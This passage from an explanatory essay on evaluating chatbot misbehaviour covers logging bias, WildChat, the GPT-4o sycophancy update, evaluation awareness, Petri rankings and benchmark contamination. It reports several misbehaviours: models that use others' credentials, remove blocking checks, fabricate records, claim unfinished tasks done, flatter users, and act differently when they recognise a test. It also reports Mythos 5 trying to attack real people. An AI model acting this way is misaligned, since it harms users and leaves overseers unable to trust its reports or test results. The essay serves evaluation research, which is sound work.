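Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. All the polls together may have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large survey, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Trump's supporters, who were slightly less likely than other voters to report their choice. With f = 0.01 and |ρ| = 0.005, the formula gives an effective sample size of 0.0101 × 40,000, or about 400. In an evenly divided electorate, the 2.3 million answers would put Trump's support about 2.5 points too low, even though the usual margin of error would be less than a tenth of a point.

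The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot's logs. Suppose an evaluator can see 1 million of a service's 100 million conversations. A model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 conversations, but those conversations are 30% less likely than others to be logged, perhaps because people discuss sensitive matters in a mode that the company does not record. The logs will then contain about 70 cases per 100,000, even though the correlation between misbehaviour and being logged has a magnitude of only about 0.001. An estimate of the misbehaviour rate from about 11,000 random conversations would typically be about as far off as one from the million logged conversations. Ten million logged conversations with the same bias would give no better an estimate.

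Logs that differ from real use distort a comparison between two models less than they distort each model's measured rate of misbehaviour. If both measured rates are 30% too low, the ratio between them is still correct. But this requires both models to misbehave in the same kinds of conversation. A new model that misbehaves mainly in the kinds of conversation missing from the logs will look better than it is.

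The evaluator cannot estimate ρ from the dataset alone, because it contains no excluded items to compare with the included ones. Meng's formula also assumes that the dataset is part of the population, which is not true of old conversations used to predict next month's. The same problem still arises there, because a fixed bias does not average out as the dataset grows. Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino (2026), in *You Get What You Sample*, showed this with security flaws on websites. Random samples from Tranco, a list of popular sites, gave rates up to 19.6 percentage points away from those for a much broader collection of 24.8 million hosts, and larger samples did not close the gap.

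### WildChat in place of private traffic

Researchers without access to a company's logs have to rely on public conversations, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes WildChat as probably the best public collection. WildChat's makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. Users needed no account and were exempt from the usual usage limits. These terms may have attracted people who could not pay, people in countries without ChatGPT, and people seeking prohibited content. Heavy users also account for a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

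*WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, reports that 53% of the turns are in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. A later release with 4.8 million conversations has sudden spikes in traffic, which *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces to large numbers of prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation. A random sample from those spikes would contain many near-copies of a few prompts.

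Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much these differences matter by replaying about 100,000 random WildChat conversations with recent models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and comparing the rates of misbehaviour with those in actual ChatGPT use. The WildChat estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. If a behaviour's true rate is 20 per 100,000, an error by a factor of 2.44 gives an estimate of about 8 or 49, and a factor of 1.75 gives about 11 or 35.

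Much of WildChat's error would therefore have remained even if its conversations had been recent. For comparison, using GPT-5.2's real rates to forecast GPT-5.4's would have given an error of about a factor of 1.8 (the geometric mean over the 20 categories). WildChat is mainly useful to people who do not have those rates.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) added two older models, o3 and GPT-5. In that analysis, 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, and the correlation between estimated and real rates was 0.65. Estimates this accurate can separate common failures from very rare ones, but they are too imprecise for most decisions about a particular behaviour.

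According to both publications, WildChat contains some information about which of two models is worse, and graders do less well when they cannot see a model's reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error for misaligned conduct, reasoning visible | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
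| Average error for misaligned conduct, reasoning hidden | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |
| Comparing models on one behaviour | Right for 63.9% of pairs | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |

Guessing would be right for 50% of pairs, so 63.9% is a modest improvement. The increase from 2.5 to 3.1 was not statistically significant. For some behaviours the loss is much greater than the average. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled without the reasoning, which makes sense because a confident reply doesn't show the doubts behind it.

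WildChat can still reveal a fault that did not exist when people wrote the conversations. Sheahan and Carroll report that GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator at similar rates on WildChat prompts and in real use.

The largest errors were for behaviours tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll put six of their 19 categories in this group and report that its errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 for misaligned conduct, since six of the eight categories of misaligned conduct are in the agentic group. A few enormous errors probably account for most of the 37-fold difference, while the 3.6 appears to be a geometric mean, which is less affected by extreme values. A second measure, which accounts for chance variation in rare events, also showed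 significantly larger errors for the agentic group, so the finding that its errors are larger is more reliable than the 37-fold estimate.

A likely reason is that WildChat contains little of the material that leads to such behaviour. About two-thirds of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real rates in this test came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with tools are much less common than in a coding product such as Codex. The mismatch with WildChat could well be worse for coding agents.

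### Which weeks, and whose conversations

Private logs also go out of date, though more slowly. To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour between 12 and 26 March 2026, Williams and colleagues used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, a period that includes the winter holidays. They had chosen long windows to cover more kinds of use and to reduce the influence of any one season. They later found that the rate of a typical category of behaviour varied more from week to week while the same model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. The difference between models was greater only for the categories with the largest changes.

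They conclude that using only the most recent traffic might improve the forecasts. The evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks and the team did not rerun the forecasts with a shorter window. The weekly variation is another reason to give both models the same conversations instead of comparing an old model's rate in January with a new model's rate in March.

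The sample also included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and only those with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5 and its successors. Besides the temporary chats, enterprise accounts and attachments already mentioned, Williams and colleagues excluded OpenAI's own employees, Codex, and the API (the service through which other companies build on the models). They applied the same exclusions to the real conversations they used to check the forecasts, so they could have missed large errors in the forecasts for business customers.

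### Five hundred prime numbers

In July 2023, many people took *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 500 questions, each asking whether a number was prime. From March to June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

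Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes. They excluded numbers with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Whatever the number, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In most cases, the models did not check whether the number had divisors, even when they wrote out the steps for doing so.

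The table shows how the verdict on GPT-4 depends on the mix of numbers. The first row gives the measured accuracy. The other rows assume that each version calls any number prime as often as it did in the original test.

| Numbers tested | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| All prime | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half prime, half composite | 50% | 50% |
| Random whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | 13% | 87% |

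About 11% of the whole numbers in that range are prime. With a random sample of them, the same change in behaviour would have looked like a dramatic improvement. (Real models would do better than the last row suggests on easy cases such as even numbers.)

Better sampling would have been enough here. The original set contained only primes, and adding any reasonable number of composite numbers, rather than more primes, would have shown that the models were guessing. The set did detect a real change in behaviour, the reversal of GPT-4's default answer. The mistake was to treat accuracy on primes alone as a measure of mathematical ability.

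The study's programming test had a different problem, which was its scoring. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. More varied programming problems would not have changed that result.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began rolling back the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the tests before release did not stop the update.

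OpenAI's fixed test sets mostly gave good results, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI says the sets were not broad or deep enough to catch it. They probably contained too few conversations in which agreeing with the user does harm, such as requests for personal advice from someone who is angry or distressed. The company later acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its work.

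Better sampling alone would probably not have been enough, because OpenAI had also tried the update on a small group of real users, who seemed to like it. The company judged this trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. People often prefer a reply that agrees with them, so these measures could favour a model that agreed too readily. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so the trial partly measured what the training had rewarded.

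A random sample of real conversations could have revealed the change if somebody had compared the tone of the old and new replies, or if a grader had checked for sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the numbers looked good, and later called this the wrong decision.

### Faults that were not in the prompts

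In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse replies than usual, although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran the models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The third sometimes excluded the most probable next word from consideration, depending on conditions such as how many requests the computer was processing together, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

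Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were noisy. The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. If a misrouted request was 10 percentage points more likely to fail, the overall failure rate would have risen by 0.08 points at first and 1.6 points at the peak. A test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points for a model that gets half of them right, so neither increase would stand out from the noise.

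The share of people affected was much higher. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bad replies came in clusters.

No choice of prompts would have revealed these faults on a correctly working test server. The evaluator would have had to test across the conditions under which real requests run, including different servers, hardware and times of day. For outsiders, the service used to reach the model also matters. Misrouting affected less than 0.0004% of requests sent through Google's cloud service, so an outsider testing Claude there would have needed at least 750,000 requests for a 95% chance of encountering it once. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

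A second set of problems, from 2026, shows both kinds of gap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code to three changes made in March and April. One was an instruction to keep replies short. The company had tested it for weeks and seen no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set it ran later showed a 3% drop. A better selection of test items was enough to reveal this fault.

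Another change was supposed to delete old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. A sample of real sessions would have included many with such a pause, but replaying their text without the pause might not have triggered the bug.

### Comparing a collection with real use

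Some of these mismatches are easy to check for in advance. The evaluator can take a random sample of recent real requests and compare it with the collection by language, topic, conversation length and date. Comparing the number of messages per conversation would show that WildChat has few long exchanges. Plotting the number of conversations per day would reveal the spikes of templated prompts.

WildChat used another check, which does not require choosing features beforehand. It trained a language model on one collection and measured how well the model predicted the text of another. If a model trained on the collection predicts real requests much worse than unseen text from the collection, the collection probably lacks something that real requests contain.

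Researchers without access to a provider's logs can compare a collection with published usage statistics instead. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares WildChat conversations with OpenAI's own usage figures, but treats the differences as descriptive because the two sources may differ in period, users and method of classification.

If the collection and real use contain the same kinds of request in different proportions, the evaluator can reweight the results. Each group's weight is its share of real use divided by its share of the collection. Suppose 90% of a service's requests are in English, as in the earlier example, and the evaluator tests a model on WildChat, treating each turn as an item.

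| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of WildChat | 53% | 47% |
| Share of real requests | 90% | 10% |
| Weight | 1.70 | 0.21 |
| Rate of misbehaviour | 2% | 12% |

The weights lower the overall rate from 6.7% to the correct 3%, but they also make the estimate less precise. A weighted sample of n items gives roughly the same precision as n/(1 + CV²) equally weighted items, where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here CV² is 0.55, so 1,000 weighted items give about the same precision as 650 equally weighted ones.

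The correction works only if the requests within each group resemble real ones. If the Russian speakers in WildChat ask for prohibited content more often than a service's own Russian-speaking users do, weighting by language leaves that bias in place. Weighting by more features helps, but dividing the items by language, topic, length and date at once soon produces groups with only a few items and very large weights. Meng warns that weighting often reduces the error of a self-selected dataset but rarely removes it, because the evaluator can seldom estimate the weights accurately enough.

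Reweighting cannot make up for requests that the collection lacks altogether, such as those with attachments. The evaluator has to collect or write some, test the models on them separately, and multiply the rate of the behaviour by these requests' share of real use to estimate how much they add to the overall rate. The estimate is unreliable if the new examples differ from the real requests they represent.

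An evaluator who knows the old model's rate in real use can also estimate the new model's rate by multiplying the old rate by the ratio of the new model's rate to the old model's on the collection, as in the earlier harassment example. Meng recommends using past elections in a similar way, since the final count shows how large the selection bias was. Scaling is least reliable when the new model misbehaves in different situations from the old one.

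## Whether designed tests and real conversations give the same verdict

Designed tests deliberately differ from real use. Evaluators set up situations that users seldom create, because waiting for them to appear in the logs could take millions of conversations. OpenAI adds that some failures would be too harmful to discover first in deployment. Its auditor agents, which repeatedly alter a task to provoke misbehaviour, have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost ones. A random sample of ordinary conversations might not include any of these failures.

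Those who prefer sampled conversations object that models often recognise a designed test and may act differently when they do. The score would then measure how a model behaves when tested, which is of limited use for predicting how it will treat users.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real ChatGPT conversations, in replays of such conversations, and in a collection of designed tests. The collection contained tests for scheming or reward hacking and tests of ability, including SWE-bench (programming tasks from real software projects), the mathematics competition AIME, and two tests that OpenAI keeps private.

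They used three measures. For evaluation detection, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the whole record of a run and classified it as real use or a test. For verbalised awareness, a monitor checked whether the model's reasoning stated that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct. The third measure was metagaming, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, define as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the story of the task. A model that reasons about how a grader will score its answer is metagaming, even if its reasoning never mentions being tested.

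| Measure | Real conversations | Designed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the run as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning states that it is an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The replayed conversations stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures. The detector therefore classified at most about 14% of replays as tests, and the model stated its awareness of being tested in at most about 0.05%. Both rates are far below those for alignment tests.

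The detection figures show that a model could recognise nearly every designed test when asked, but not that it was thinking about this while it worked. The detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

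Newer models show more signs of test awareness. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) pre-release tests, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.2's 26.8%, because the tests differed and considering the possibility of a test is a weaker sign of awareness than stating it as a fact. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

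Models can also recognise replayed conversations as tests. The low rates of test awareness for GPT-5.2 came from chat replays, where only the final reply is simulated. OpenAI saw test awareness much more often with GPT-6 Astra when it replayed coding tasks, which also required simulated tools.

### When recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise every test and still give accurate results if it behaves the same way in tests as in real conversations. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance and complains that developers report how often a model recognises a test but not how that changes its behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge examine signs of the model's internal state during automated audits. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43%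 of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures suggest that awareness affects behaviour, but they don't show how much or in which direction.

The best way to measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour is to change that belief and keep the task the same. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes an Anthropic experiment that came close to this. Researchers found patterns of internal activity linked to fake or suspicious content and suppressed them while the model took a test. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Suppressing those patterns may also have made the model less cautious in other ways, which would make the effect of awareness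 look larger than it is.

In another study, models behaved worse in the setting where they more often showed awareness of being tested. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test called Respecting Warnings and in similar situations from real use of Codex. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

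The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that it tested respect for warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it tested resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads). A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. However, these beliefs were not randomly assigned, and the test matched real cases only approximately.

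Since awareness can move a score either way, an evaluator can't apply a standard correction. It can also distort a comparison between two models that took exactly the same test. Suppose both misbehave in 10% of runs when they believe the situation is real and in 2% when they believe it is a test. If the old model recognises the test in 20% of runs, its measured rate is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

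If the new model recognises the test in 90% of runs, its measured rate is 2.8%. It then seems three times as safe as the old model, although it would behave no better with real users.

Excluding runs where a model mentions a test is a useful check, but it leaves in runs where the model recognised the test without mentioning it. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

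Bad behaviour in a test is evidence of a fault even if the model thought nothing was at stake. A model that does harm whenever it believes a situation is unreal is dangerous if it is sometimes wrong about that. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to tamper with software to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

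A pass is harder to interpret than a failure, since the model may have passed only because it recognised the test. But a failure shows only that the model can misbehave in that way. The Respecting Warnings result is a reason not to treat the failure rate in a test as the failure rate in real use, or even as a lower limit on it.

### Petri and WildChat rank models alike

A test can give the wrong rates and still rank models correctly. In the Respecting Warnings study, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production, although every model scored lower in the test than in production. The challenging prompts in Williams and colleagues' forecasts, by contrast, were little better than chance at predicting how a behaviour would change.

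Sheahan and Carroll made a broader comparison using Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic. Petri generates multi-turn conversations to test whether a model will deceive people, help with misuse, undermine oversight or try to preserve itself. The situations are invented and the stakes are high, unlike most conversations in a random sample of chats.

Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned, without giving it a list of faults, and ranked the models by how often it found something. Jan Leike had published Petri scores for 11 of these models in a January 2026 essay. For those 11, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

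The agreement is striking, but the evidence for it has two weaknesses. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in Leike's chart from their release dates. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 reversed only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

They offer two explanations and don't know which is right. One is that models have a broad tendency towards safe or unsafe behaviour, which shows both in everyday chat and under pressure. In that case, an easily collected sample of ordinary prompts would give some evidence about severe risks. The other is that common faults, such as complying too readily or making things up, largely determine Petri's overall score. Both methods would then be measuring everyday quality, and their agreement would give little evidence about severe risks.

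An invented example shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose that in 1,000 audit conversations one model has 100 ordinary faults and 2 severe ones, while another has 60 ordinary faults and 10 severe ones. If all faults count equally, the second model looks better, with 70 faults against 102, but it has five times as many severe faults. A WildChat sample would probably also favour the second model, because it would contain many ordinary faults and hardly any severe ones.

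An evaluator could decide between the explanations by scoring Petri's severe failures separately and comparing models with similar rates of ordinary faults. If the models that do worse on WildChat still commit more severe failures, that would support a broad tendency. If they don't, ordinary faults were producing the agreement. Eleven models are too few for this test, because the correlation that remains after allowing for ordinary faults would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

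The comparison also needs to account for the models' release dates. Sheahan and Carroll found that both sets of scores followed a similar trend over time, so part of the agreement may reflect general improvement between model generations. Two tests can both rank a 2026 model above one from 2024 and still disagree about two models released in the same month, which is the comparison a developer or customer usually has to make.

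An overall ranking also hides differences between behaviours. On individual behaviours, WildChat predicted only moderately well how OpenAI's models ranked in real use. If fine-tuning gives a model one severe fault and changes nothing else, the model could keep its place in the WildChat ranking.

### Items the models saw in training

A published test can also mislead if a model has memorized the answers. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI said this benchmark, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

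Suppose an old and a new model can each solve 60% of such tasks, but the new one was trained on 100 of the 500 in the test and memorized their solutions. It gets all of those right and 60% of the other 400, for a score of 68%. The 8-point gain comes entirely from memorization. Pairing the results task by task can make this false improvement look almost certain. If the models have the same outcome on every task the new one wasn't trained on, the standard error of the difference is only about 1.2 points. Averaging repeated answers doesn't remove the false gain, because the new model reproduces the memorized solutions every time.

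Held-out items, which the evaluator never publishes, keep models from training on the test as long as they stay private. Sending them to a model through its developer's service gives the developer a copy, so the evaluator needs an assurance that the developer won't train on them. The evaluator can instead use fresh items, written or collected after the newest model's training data ends, but must replace them regularly because later models may train on them once they are public.

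Running both models on published and fresh tasks gives an estimate of the effect of memory. If the new model leads by 8 points on the published tasks and the two are level on the fresh ones, memory probably accounts for the lead. It doesn't matter much if the fresh tasks are somewhat harder, because they are harder for both models. But the fresh set must be large enough, because with only 100 tasks the standard error of the difference between the models could be as much as 7 points, and a tie would prove very little.

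New items don't fix faulty scoring if their tests also reject correct solutions. Nor do they stop models from recognising that they are being tested. Nine models that Needham and colleagues examined in 2025 could often tell tests from real use, and The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that some of the best models named the benchmark, such as SWE-bench. Familiarity with the benchmark may have helped them. But GPT-5.2's detector recognised OpenAI's private tests about as reliably as the public ones, presumably from their format. An evaluator who wants to avoid both problems needs items that are new and also look like ordinary requests.

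Recent conversations come closest to meeting both conditions, but even these may have been used in training. WildChat has been public since 2024, so any newer model could have been trained on it. The private conversations that Williams and colleagues replayed could in principle also enter a later model's training data, because the users had agreed to such use. Most kinds of misbehaviour have no single correct answer to memorise, but a model could still learn to handle particular conversations well without improving on similar ones. A developer who replays its own logs should therefore keep the sampled conversations out of the next model's training data.
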